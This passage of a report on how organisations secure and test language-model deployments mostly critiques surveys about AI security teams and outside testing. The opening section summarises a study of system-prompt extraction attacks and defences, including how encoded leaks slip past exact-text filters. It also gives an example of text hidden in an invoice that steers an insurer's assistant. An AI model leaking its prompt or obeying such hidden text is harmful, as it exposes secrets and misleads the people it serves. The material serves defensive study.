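| Screening of users' messages | 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt against disclosure | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| System prompt given priority over the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other text | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences combined | None in 500 rounds |
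| All defences except the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues tested the filter alone and the full combination three times each, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring both search for exact text from the system prompt. The filter would therefore block nearly every reply that the scoring would count as a leak. Both would miss a secret that the model spelled backwards or encoded. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding a check based on meaning.

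They also conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but in their own tests, combining imperfect defences worked much better than using any of them alone. Without the output filter, the combination leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the worst reply scored 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so by their measure no secret got out. The advantage of combining defences might not last against a more persistent attacker.

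The test gives good reason to distrust short trials. The security rules placed before and after the other text had leaked only a fragment after 25 rounds, but they failed badly in round 277, after more than 2,700 attacks. A deployer that hires testers for a few days should ask whether they will also leave an automated attack running, since the extra rounds need little human time.

Deep and colleagues tested only direct attacks on secrets in a system prompt, so their results do not directly apply to the insurer's hostile email. An exact-text filter would be hard to use there because the assistant has to send people details of their own claims. The same sentence may be a proper reply to one customer and a leak to another. The insurer's code would instead have to check that the recipient is entitled to the claim file the assistant has opened.

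Their most useful advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt. If the insurer's system prompt contains a database password, its engineers can move it into the software that runs the search tool, so that the model never receives it. David C's rule applies the same principle by limiting the search tool to the verified sender's own files.

The insurer can make repairs like these without the supplier's help and confirm them with a simple test. They don't stop attacks that stay within the assistant's proper permissions. For example, a garage could hide text in its invoice that makes the assistant describe an inflated bill as normal. The insurer can respond by having a person approve large payments and by sending the example to the model's developer.

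## How surveys on security arrangements are conducted

Most organisations that deploy language models publish nothing about how they test them, so researchers use surveys to find out how common in-house teams and outside testers are. They usually send a questionnaire and publish the answers as percentages. A finding such as "half of companies have a dedicated team" depends on which companies the researchers approached, who replied, how respondents understood the question, and whether they knew the answer.

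The UK government's annual cyber security survey, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) produces with the Home Office, is a useful template because its method is published in detail. The technical report for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers 2,112 businesses, 1,085 charities and 577 educational institutions, surveyed by telephone or online between August and December 2025. The survey is about cyber security in general, but a survey of language model deployers would involve the same choices and a few harder ones.

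### Who counts, and who gets asked

Researchers first define the population, which is the group their percentages describe. DSIT leaves out sole traders, most public bodies, and businesses with no IT or online presence. A survey of deployers also needs a rule for what counts as a deployment. The insurer's claims assistant clearly qualifies. A firm whose staff use ChatGPT in a browser is a less clear case, as is one whose email program gained an assistant in a routine update. Including such firms makes nearly every office a deployer, and few will have tested anything. Excluding them leaves only firms that built something, which are more likely to employ people who can test it.

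Survey results also depend on whether researchers count firms or deployments. For example, a sample might include 97 small firms with one chatbot each and three large firms with 50 deployments each. If only the large firms have in-house teams, researchers could correctly report either that 3% of firms have a team or that in-house teams look after 61% of deployments (150 of 247).

According to DSIT, micro businesses make up 81% of UK businesses and small businesses another 16%, not counting sole traders. Many cyber security surveys cover only organisations large enough to employ security or IT professionals, so their results may apply to little more than the remaining 3%.

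Researchers next need a list to draw names from, called a sampling frame. DSIT uses a commercial database of businesses, but no comparable list exists for firms that deploy language models. Researchers could call businesses at random and ask, but if one in five had a deployment, they would need 2,500 interviews to reach 500 deployers.

Opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take online surveys, are a much cheaper source of answers, but nobody can say who is missing from them. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US government, notes that such a panel has no sampling frame and that people who would never join have no chance of being in the sample. Busy heads of security may well be among those people. When Pew Research Center compared survey results with 28 known benchmarks for American adults, panels recruited at random were wrong by 2.6 percentage points on average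 and opt-in samples by 5.8. Nobody has similar benchmarks for companies' AI security, so the error there could be larger or smaller.

Dutwin (2025) adds that opt-in samples often match benchmarks for a whole country but are less stable for subgroups. Security managers at firms with language model deployments are a very small subgroup. Dutwin runs AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits its members at random, so he has a stake in the comparison, but Pew's figures support the same conclusion.

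Finally, one employee has to answer for the whole organisation. The insurer's head of claims may assume that the supplier tested the assistant. The security manager may know only about a contracted test, and the engineers only about their own experiments. They could all answer honestly and still give different accounts of the same company. A telephone interviewer can ask for the right person, but a panel includes only people who have joined it, and two of them might work for the same firm.

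### Sampling error

Even a perfectly random sample will differ from the population by chance. The usual measure is the margin of error, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, explains in AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). If researchers repeated the survey 100 times with new samples, the result should fall within the margin of the true value about 95 times. For a share *p* and a simple random sample of *n* respondents,

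margin = 1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The margin of error is largest when the reported share is 50%. With 57 respondents, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 57), or about 13 percentage points, so a reported 50% is compatible with a true value from 37% to 63%. With 500 respondents, it is about 4 points.

| Randomly chosen respondents | Margin at a reported 50% |
|---|---|
| 57 | ±13.0 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
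| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,376 | ±2.6 points |
| 2,112 | ±2.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents, so enlarging the sample soon stops being worth the expense. The margin for a subgroup depends on how many respondents are in it. If a survey of 500 deployers includes 57 insurers, its figure for insurers has a 13-point margin.

The table's last two rows both describe DSIT's business sample. DSIT deliberately over-represented medium and large businesses and certain regions, then weighted the answers to restore the true proportions. Weighting reduces precision, so the 2,112 interviews are only as precise as 1,376 from a simple random sample. To keep interviews short, DSIT also puts some questions to a random half of the businesses, which raises the margin of error for those questions to 3.8 percentage points.

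In its March 2026 review, *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, the Office for Statistics Regulation found the survey's presentation of confidence intervals "overly complex". It asked DSIT to state the margin of error plainly and to show the size of the population behind each sample.

The margin-of-error formula works only if every member of the population had a known chance of selection, which rules out opt-in panels. The polling company Ipsos says that most market researchers know this, but that some report margins for online panels anyway. In a May 2026 talk, *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) quoted AAPOR's view that the practice is "misleading". However, since 2015 AAPOR's code has allowed measures of precision for non-random samples if researchers describe the statistical model behind them and how they checked its assumptions (AAPOR, 2016). Without that description,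 readers can infer little from "±4 points" next to a panel result except roughly how many people answered.

### Firms that do not reply

Firms that reply to a survey may differ from those that don't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 deployers have tested their systems, and 20% of them reply to a survey about testing, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers would hear from 60 firms that have tested and 70 that haven't, and would report that 46% of deployers have tested their systems instead of 30%.

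Weighting by size and sector would correct this only if size and sector explained the difference in response rates. If small insurers that test are twice as likely to reply as small insurers that don't, the weighted figure for testing is still too high.

In this example, 870 firms did not respond, so the true share of firms that had tested could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 870 had, to 93%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range requires an assumption about those firms.

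### What "a dedicated team" means

Unclear wording can do more damage than a small sample. Suppose that 10% of firms have a full-time team for AI security, and that 95% of these say so when a survey asks whether they have "a dedicated team". The other 90% of firms have no such team, but 40% of them have a few people who look at AI security when they have time, and they call this group a dedicated team. The share of firms answering yes is

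0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.455

Even though every firm answered honestly, the 45.5% that the researchers report is more than four times the true figure. Only about one in five of the firms that said yes has a full-time team.

A larger sample narrows the margin of error but leaves the estimate just as wrong. With 500 randomly chosen firms, the margin of error gives a range of about 41% to 50%. With 5,000, the range is about 44% to 47%.

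Statisticians can combine the two kinds of error in one number, the mean squared error, which adds the square of the bias to the square of the standard error. With 500 respondents the standard error here is about 2.2 points and the bias is 35.5, so the combined error is

√( 2.2² + 35.5² ) ≈ 35.6 points

Sampling contributes almost nothing to it, yet a published margin of error would reflect only sampling.

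Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose reporting the square root of the largest possible mean squared error as a "total margin of error". AAPOR says that nobody can know the exact error in a poll, because the error from faulty questions and interviewing cannot be measured. This is close to Dominitz and Manski's position, since they calculate a worst case rather than the actual error. For the dedicated team question, the worst-case margin would be so wide that its main use would be to show that the question badly needs rewriting.

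Loose wording also hides trends. If the share of firms with a full-time team doubled to 20%, the share answering yes would rise only to 51%. That 5.5-point increase is smaller than the margin of error of about 6 points for the difference between two samples of 500, so the researchers might report no clear change. If instead the phrase became popular and half of the firms without a full-time team began to use it, the reported figure would rise to 54.5% even though no firm had added a team.

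Researchers could call back some respondents to find out what they had meant. If the call-backs revealed the rates of 95% and 40%, simple arithmetic would recover the truth:

(45.5 − 40) / (95 − 40) = 10%

But the correction is sensitive to the call-back results. If the second rate from the call-backs were 35% instead of 40%, the estimate would jump to 17.5%. Defining the team in the question is safer.

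### Sensitive questions and missing knowledge

If a deployer admits in a survey that it has never tested its assistant, that answer would interest customers and regulators, and also attackers if it leaked. DSIT warns that organisations may give answers that make them look good, and that those with the worst incidents may decline to take part. It has no direct evidence of this, but it assures respondents that their answers are confidential and anonymous.

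Respondents who want to look good have a reason to understate incidents and overstate their teams and tests. Because of this bias, readers could easily see many teams and few incidents in the results and conclude that the teams are working.

Honest respondents may not know the answer either. DSIT notes that organisations can report only the breaches they have detected, so its survey may underestimate the total. After the hostile email, the insurer would honestly report no incidents, because none of its staff saw the attack. A rival with better monitoring might report several and look less safe than the insurer as a result.

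Respondents may also not know about a test that another department bought, or what the model's developer has tested. Many organisations don't track what a breach costs them, so DSIT now calls the figures it collects "perceived" costs.

How researchers count "don't know" answers can greatly change a survey's result. If 30 of 100 respondents say their firm has tested its deployments, 30 say it hasn't and 40 don't know, researchers can report that 30% of firms test, or exclude the "don't know" answers and report 50%.

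### Who paid, and when they asked

The organisation that pays for a survey usually helps choose the questions, the sample and the results to publicise. A company that sells AI security tests can make attacks look common without falsifying anything, for example, by counting every strange chatbot reply as an "incident". Government departments also have their own interests, but DSIT at least publishes its method and questionnaire.

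Readers can judge a sponsored survey more fairly if they know how the researchers conducted it. In a disclosure template, AAPOR asks for the dates of data collection, the sample size for each list or panel and, for random samples, the sampling error. In surveys on AI security, the full question wording is at least as important.

Even a careful survey can have a misleading date in its title. DSIT conducted its "2025" survey between August and December 2024, and has since switched to labels such as "2025/2026" to avoid misleading people. A year-old figure about language model security may describe deployments that no longer exist.

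Measuring trends also requires a consistent method. Between 2012 and 2015, the UK government published surveys on similar topics that relied on volunteers answering online and gave more weight to large businesses. DSIT says those results cannot be compared with the current series. A chart combining the two would partly reflect the change in who answered.

### Interviews and documents

Questionnaires are good for counting if everyone understands the questions in the same way. An interviewer can ask what a respondent means by "team", who is in it and what happened the last time it found something. DSIT therefore follows its questionnaire with longer interviews, 44 in the latest round. The Office for Statistics Regulation praised these interviews for their insight into how organisations respond to risks. However, researchers can interview only a few people and must rely on those who agree to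 take part.

Recruiting participants can be difficult. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) searched public websites for collections of red-teaming prompts and found 107 qualified people who had created or used them. They ranked them by the downloads and citations their work had received, invited 76, and interviewed the 22 who accepted. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and one was still at school.

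The researchers also excluded work on security exploits, so the study mostly concerns harmful content and provides very little information about teams that protect a product like the insurer's assistant. Its participants had published something, which many in-house testers can't do. But the interviews produced details that a questionnaire might miss. Twenty participants thought of red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, and two as detecting offensive or contradictory text. A survey that asked "Do you red-team your models?" would have counted both groups as doing the same thing. One participant also said that OpenAI had cut off their laboratory's access to its models because the red-teaming work had broken the terms of use.

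People tend to describe their work as tidier than it was. To limit this, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each participant's published work beforehand and asked about specific decisions. Researchers could do the same with a company's disclosure policy or test reports.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed professionals with an online questionnaire for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They recruited participants through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cyber security and a message board for their university's alumni. Of the 24 people who enquired, 12 qualified and were paid $5 each to take part. A separate group of 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two practice challenges, which tested a teaching method rather than how companies arrange their security.

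Five of the 12 professionals had found vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that the group is too small to represent the industry and that many participants had studied at Carnegie Mellon.

They also report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. But the question they used to measure concern, as printed in the paper's appendix, was whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", and someone could agree strongly with that without worrying about attacks at all. They ran six statistical tests on the 12 people's answers. Three gave p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only one, for education in privacy, would pass a stricter threshold that corrects for running six tests.

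Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry handle the fairness, safety, privacy and security of AI. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 participants. Twenty-eight papers used surveys, three observed and questioned people as they worked, and two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is self-reported by practitioners.

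A review by Deng and colleagues gives an example of how much the choice of respondents may matter. Four surveys asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and privacy came first in all four. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two surveys and lower in the other two, which the reviewers attribute to differences in the samples and settings.

The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it leaves out the commercial surveys that companies usually quote. Most of the studies it covers do not focus on generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them an inside view of one large company but also a connection to the industry under review. The reviewers say access to practitioners is still a serious constraint and recommend longer studies inside companies.

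Researchers can analyze public documents without a company's cooperation. Piao and colleagues classified the policies of 264 vendors this way, and other researchers can check the same pages. But a published policy does not show whether anyone follows it, and an excellent in-house team may publish nothing about its work. Internal test reports and repair records would be much better evidence, though few companies let outsiders read them. Interviews can also reveal what companies leave out of their policies. Ren and colleagues' 17 interviews revealed pressure from managers, which no company would describe in a public policy.

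### Questions that would measure the arrangements

A better questionnaire would replace labels such as "dedicated team" with quantities. The following questions are for organisations with at least one language model deployment and cover the previous 12 months. Respondents should say whether each answer comes from records or is an estimate, and "don't know" should be an option.

1. How many employees spent at least half of their working time looking for security flaws in your language model deployments? How many hours did all employees spend on this, including those who did it occasionally?
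2. How many separate products or processes in your organisation used a language model? In how many of them did someone deliberately try to break the security, with permission?
3. For each system tested, who did the testing: your employees, a firm you hired, outsiders seeking a bounty, other independent researchers, or the supplier?
4. How many separate flaws did each of these groups find? Count several attacks as one flaw if a single repair would stop them all.
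5. How many of those flaws has your organisation fixed, and in how many cases did someone repeat the attack to check? How many are waiting for a supplier, and how many have you decided to accept?

Suppose two of the insurer's engineers each spend one day a week attacking the claims assistant. The insurer might say yes if asked whether it has a "dedicated team". Here it would report that no employee spends half their time on the work and that the work takes about 700 hours in total, so readers could judge for themselves whether that amounts to a team.

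Answers to the fourth question should be read with care because a company that tests more will usually find more. The insurer should not look worse than a firm that found nothing because it did no testing. The number of systems tested and the hours spent help distinguish the two, and answers to the fifth question show whether the work led to repairs.

No single employee is likely to know all the answers, so researchers should send the questions in advance and ask the respondent to consult colleagues. They should also test the questions on a few people first and ask them how they arrived at each number. If two people in the same company count its deployments differently, researchers should clarify their definition of a deployment before publishing any percentages.

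## What surveys report about teams and outside testing

The case for in-house research assumes that deployers employ people who can do it, but two published estimates of how many do differ widely. SandboxAQ's *AI Adoption Outpacing AI Security* (2025) reports that 10% of companies have a dedicated AI security team. Microsoft's *Accelerate AI transformation with strong security* reports 45%, with another 35% planning one. Nearly half of large companies may have staff who could test their own deployments if Microsoft's figure is right, but under SandboxAQ's, most would have to take people off other work, hire outsiders or go without.

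### Where the 10% and the 45% come from

Both companies sell security products, and each worked with a research firm.

| | SandboxAQ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the survey | April 2025 | June 2024 |
| Research firm | GLG | MDC Research Group |
| Respondents | 102 senior security leaders | 402 people who make decisions about IT and data security |
| Countries | US and EU | US, UK, Canada, Australia and other English-speaking markets |
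| Employers | Highly regulated sectors, including finance, health care and telecoms | Companies with at least 1,000 employees |
| Have a dedicated team | 10% | 45% |
| Plan to have one | Not given | 35% |

SandboxAQ's press release says only that the company surveyed more than 100 leaders. The exact number comes from Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t*. Microsoft's paper also describes a July 2024 survey of 409 people in the US, and does not state whether the team figures come from that survey or the June one. The June survey is more likely, because the foreword credits the work with MDC.

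Chance explains very little of the gap. If both companies had sampled at random, the true share would probably be about 5% to 17% based on SandboxAQ's result, and 40% to 50% based on Microsoft's. The lower figure is also the more recent one, which makes the conflict worse. If the companies in Microsoft's survey had carried out their plans, the share with a team would have been rising towards 80% by the time of SandboxAQ's survey.

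Company size could explain some of the difference. Microsoft left out companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, while SandboxAQ's release doesn't report company sizes. If 45% of large companies have a team and no smaller company does, a sample with about 22% large companies would produce SandboxAQ's 10% figure (0.22 × 45% ≈ 10%). That is possible, but senior security leaders in banking or telecoms are quite likely to work for large employers, so the share of large companies may be higher.

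SandboxAQ may also have counted some companies that had little AI to protect. According to Cyber Magazine's *SandboxAQ*, the survey targeted organisations running AI in production, but SandboxAQ reports that only 79% of the organisations surveyed did. Excluding the other 21% would raise the share with a team to 13% at most.

The wording of the question is the most likely explanation, but readers can't check it because neither Microsoft's paper nor SandboxAQ's release includes the question. Microsoft describes these teams as "cross-functional" and recommends a committee that includes people from security, IT, legal, compliance and risk management. The median team had 24 members, though this figure includes the intended size of teams that did not exist yet. Few companies would employ 24 full-time specialists in AI security, but a committee could easily have that many members.

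SandboxAQ, by contrast, reports that traditional IT or security teams are responsible for AI security in most organisations. This suggests that its respondents distinguished a dedicated team from an existing one. A company whose ordinary security staff also look after AI might have counted as having a team in Microsoft's survey and as lacking one in SandboxAQ's. The earlier invented survey, in which 10% of firms had a full-time team but 45.5% claimed a dedicated one, shows that a difference in definition could produce a gap this large, though it is not evidence that this happened here.

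Each company also benefits from the figure it published. SandboxAQ uses its release to promote AQtive Guard, a product that is easier to sell if companies seem unprepared. In its paper, Microsoft recommends four steps, beginning with a dedicated team and ending with a comprehensive security product, and this advice is more persuasive if other companies already seem to be following it. Both companies have also described their results less precisely elsewhere, though this is not evidence that either altered them. A Microsoft blog post combines the 45% and the 35% into a single figure of 80% that "have or plan to have" a team. SandboxAQ reported that 6% of organisations had AI-native protections across both their IT and AI systems, but its general manager for cyber security, Marc Manzano, then made the much stronger claim to Help Net Security that just 6% had "any kind of AI security controls".

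Separate AI security teams were probably uncommon in 2025, though many large companies seem to have given the job to somebody. Neither survey supports an estimate for a small deployer such as the letting agency.

### What other company surveys ask

Several other surveys cover testing or responsibility for AI security. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 security and IT practitioners and, separately, 57 senior security leaders. The SANS Institute sells security training and names 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft (SANS Institute, 2026). More than a third of the practitioners worked in technology or cyber security companies, so they are not typical of staff at organisations that only use a language model.

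Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system), surveyed security leaders and practitioners about their language model deployments. ITPro's *Cyber professionals call for a 'strategic pause' on AI adoption* reports the results but gives no sample size.

Two more surveys cover who is in charge. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud study finds governance maturity is strongest predictor* discloses that Google financed one and helped write its questions. The security company Proofpoint (2025) published the other, and Business Wire carries the detailed figures.

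| Survey | Year | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, reported by Bromiley | 2026 | 57 leaders | A formal programme for managing AI risk | 50% have one |
| SANS, reported by Bromiley | 2026 | 536 practitioners | The same | 36% have one |
| SANS, reported by Bromiley | 2026 | 536 practitioners | Use of AI in red team work | 61% use it |
| SANS, reported by Bromiley | 2026 | 536 practitioners | AI security assessments and penetration testing | 30% |
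| Cobalt, reported by ITPro | 2025 | Not given | Regular security assessments of language model deployments | A third do not conduct them |
| SandboxAQ | 2025 | 102 leaders | A full AI-specific security assessment | 28% have conducted one |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Google | 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | Who leads the protection of AI | Security teams in 53% of organisations |
| Proofpoint | 2025 | 275 security and business leaders | Who owns AI security | Chief information officers 29%, chief information security officers 14.5% |

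Bromiley treats the 14-point gap between leaders and practitioners as a real difference in perception, because SANS put the same question to both groups. He suggests that either the programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal".

But with only 57 leaders, the margin of error for the gap is nearly as large as the gap itself:

1.96 × √( 0.50 × 0.50 / 57 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 536 ) ≈ 13.6 points

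Even with random samples, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points. SANS also does not report matching leaders with practitioners from the same companies, so the two groups may have described different employers. Bromiley adds that some leaders claimed to have a formal programme while still in the early stages of writing a policy. The published figures don't show this, because 50% and 44% add up to less than 100% and could describe separate groups.

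The SANS figures are still a good reason to ask more than one person in each company. They provide little information about testing, because a company can have a formal programme for managing AI risk without anyone ever attacking its deployments to test them.

The 61% of practitioners who use AI in red team work use it to carry out, plan or write up attacks, and the target can be any system. A tester who asks a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails is using AI in red team work, even if nobody has tested the company's own chatbot. The practitioners' other answers fit this reading. They valued AI for turning findings into lists of repairs and for making simulations more realistic, and their main worry was that automated attacks would damage live systems. The share rose from 33% in 2025, but the increase is not evidence that more companies attack their own language model deployments.

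SANS's 30% figure for assessments and penetration testing is more relevant to this subject. This was the practitioners' most common activity in governing AI. The four activities Bromiley lists add up to 91%, so respondents may have had to choose only one. If so, the share doing some testing could be higher. The category also combines real attacks with assessments that could be done at a desk.

Bromiley also reports a SANS finding that 69% of organisations run "AI-specific third-party assessments". These are checks on suppliers, so the figure does not show that 69% of organisations hire outside testers. In the same group, 47% also trust suppliers to manage their own AI risk without an audit. Bromiley concludes that the assessments must consist of filling in forms. That may be too strong, since a company could examine one supplier closely and trust another.

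About two-thirds of organisations in Cobalt's survey reported "regular" assessments, while barely a quarter in SandboxAQ's reported "full" ones. The difference in wording could account for much of the gap. A company that scans its chatbot for known weaknesses every month has regular assessments but may never have carried out a full one. Cobalt's question also covered security assessments in general, with penetration tests as one example, so its two-thirds may include companies that have never tested a model by attacking it.

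Respondents' confidence is a poor substitute for data on teams or outside testing. AQtive Guard's *The AI Security Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that 77% of SandboxAQ's respondents felt able to defend against AI threats, but only 28% of respondents' organisations had conducted a full assessment. At least 49% of respondents must therefore have felt confident without one.

Cobalt's customers resolved only 21% of the serious flaws that Cobalt found in language model applications. ITPro reports that many organisations lack the in-house expertise to assess and repair such flaws, but gives no figure.

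HackerOne, which sells external reviews of AI systems, has reported that 68% of the people it surveyed favoured such reviews. HackerOne asked what people thought best, and someone can favour an outside review without having the budget for one, so the 68% does not measure how many companies use outside reviewers.

The two surveys' different answers about whether security staff are in charge may be compatible, because a security team can lead the daily work while a chief information officer, who often manages that team, formally owns the risk. The samples also differ, since Proofpoint's included business leaders. Being responsible for AI security doesn't necessarily mean having time to look for flaws, and the Cloud Security Alliance's 53% would include a security manager who approves each new chatbot but has never attacked one.

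### What official statistics add

The UK government has run two relevant surveys, both independent of vendors. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) focuses on AI. The Cyber Security Breaches Survey covers AI only briefly but has much better sampling.

For the AI survey, IFF Research telephoned 10,924 businesses in January and February 2024 and completed 350 interviews, 239 with businesses using AI and 111 with businesses planning to. The interviewers asked the businesses already using AI whether they had cyber security practices or processes specifically for the AI they deployed. Forty per cent said yes, 47% said no and 13% didn't know.

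Of the businesses that had bought ready-made AI products, 31% had specific practices, compared with 63% of those that had paid someone else to develop their AI. The 63% figure is based on 35 businesses. Businesses that had built their own AI were about as likely as the rest to have such practices, although they would seem to have the best technical staff for the job.

DSIT then asked those who had or planned such practices to describe them. This is what makes the survey especially useful.

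| Practice | Share of the 150 businesses |
|---|---|
| Firewalls for AI | 27% |
| Ensuring that personal data is not shared with third parties | 19% |
| Employing an external provider | 9% |
| Login or password protection | 7% |
| Policies on use | 7% |
| Staff training in cyber security | 2% |
| Don't know | 29% |

The full list has no category for attacking the AI system or for a dedicated team. Some of the external providers may have carried out tests, but the answers don't show whether they did, so the 40% is a poor measure of testing. More than a quarter of those who said they had or planned specific practices could not name any. DSIT thinks this may be because some respondents did not work in IT.

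When DSIT asked all 350 businesses which security features they expected AI companies to build into their products, 39% said none and 33% were unsure.

The survey has two important weaknesses. It covers many kinds of AI, and only 132 of the businesses used software that processes or generates language. DSIT also deliberately included many medium and large businesses and did not weight the answers, because the weights would have been too large for such a small sample. DSIT warns that the results do not represent British business as a whole. For example, 33% of the businesses had carried out a penetration test in the previous year, three times the share in the 2023 Breaches Survey.

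The latest Breaches Survey is a better guide to ordinary companies because it uses a random sample. DSIT found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks, which is about 7% of all businesses. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird.

The 40% from early 2024 is a share of businesses already using AI, while the 24% from late 2025 is a share of a group that also includes businesses still considering it, which have little reason to secure it yet. The fall therefore does not mean that security got worse. About 96 of the 239 users in the earlier survey had specific security practices, which is 27% of all 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. That is close to 24%, although the comparison is rough because the earlier survey overrepresented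 large businesses.

### What this means for ordinary deployers

The Breaches Survey suggests that at most about 24% of UK businesses that use, adopt or consider AI have a dedicated AI security team, since a business with such a team would presumably report having practices to manage AI risk. The true share is probably far smaller, because a password policy might also count as a practice. This does not contradict Microsoft's 45%, because companies with 1,000 employees are a tiny fraction of British businesses.

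DSIT also recorded the job titles of the people who answered its questions. Interviewers had asked for whoever was most responsible for cyber security.

| Size of business | Respondents with an IT job title | Businesses with an external security provider |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9 employees) | 3% | 44% |
| Small (10–49) | Very few | 64% |
| Medium (50–249) | 27% | 70% |
| Large (250 or more) | 39% | 42% |

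DSIT cautions that these job titles do not show exactly how companies organise the work, because interviewers sometimes reached a colleague instead. In small businesses, though, the most common respondent was a general office manager. The letting agency probably has nobody who could test its chatbot properly, and campaigning for such firms to build in-house teams would be unrealistic. The insurer is more likely to have IT staff, but they may never have attacked a language model.

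Many organizations get outside help with general security, so many deployers already have a firm they could ask about testing. However, that firm may do no testing and only install updates and provide basic IT support.

Vulnerability audits show in more detail how companies divide security work between their own staff and outsiders. In the previous year, 18% of businesses had carried out one. Of these, 39% used only outsiders, 28% used only their own staff and 28% used both. Among large businesses that ran audits, 57% used both. This is the best official evidence that combining internal and external work is normal for companies that can afford it, but it concerns security as a whole. The audits also may not have involved any attacks. They most often checked whether the business had a cyber security strategy, and many checked whether board members took part in discussions.

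Penetration testing is nearer to what a deployer needs, and only 13% of businesses had done any in the previous year. Even if all of them belonged to the 31% that use, adopt or consider AI, no more than 42% of that group could have run a penetration test on any system:

13 / 31 ≈ 42%

The share of businesses that had tested a language model deployment is probably much lower than 13%, because a penetration test may cover only a website or an office network. The 13% is also only an approximate upper limit, since a business that asked an employee to try a few hostile prompts might not call that a penetration test. Neither official survey separates tests by employees from tests by hired firms, so the 13% doesn't show how common contracted testing is.

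Insurers may do somewhat better than most. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 72% of financial and insurance businesses had an outside provider managing their cyber security, and 64% had carried out a vulnerability audit. But the survey covered only 50 of these businesses, all of which used AI or planned to, and the audits did not necessarily include AI.

Piao and colleagues found that about 40% of AI vendors had a bug bounty. None of these survey figures measures how many ordinary deployers run one, so this is the nearest evidence. The share among ordinary deployers is probably much lower, because few small firms have anyone in an IT job who could check bug reports.

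More recent government work focuses on firms that sell security services, so it does not fill these gaps. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* describes the services on offer, and *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security* invited answers from suppliers until 23 January 2026. A count of suppliers could show whether deployers have anyone to hire, but not how many deployers hire them.

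Zeltser, who is running a survey with Sounil Yu, argues that existing surveys measure AI adoption, incidents and policies but not which assets companies protect or who decides how. Their ten questions cover both, as well as whether the protection comes from existing tools, specialist vendors or AI providers. That would improve on asking about "dedicated teams". However, they have invited anyone whose job includes securing AI, so their results will tend to leave out companies where nobody has that job.
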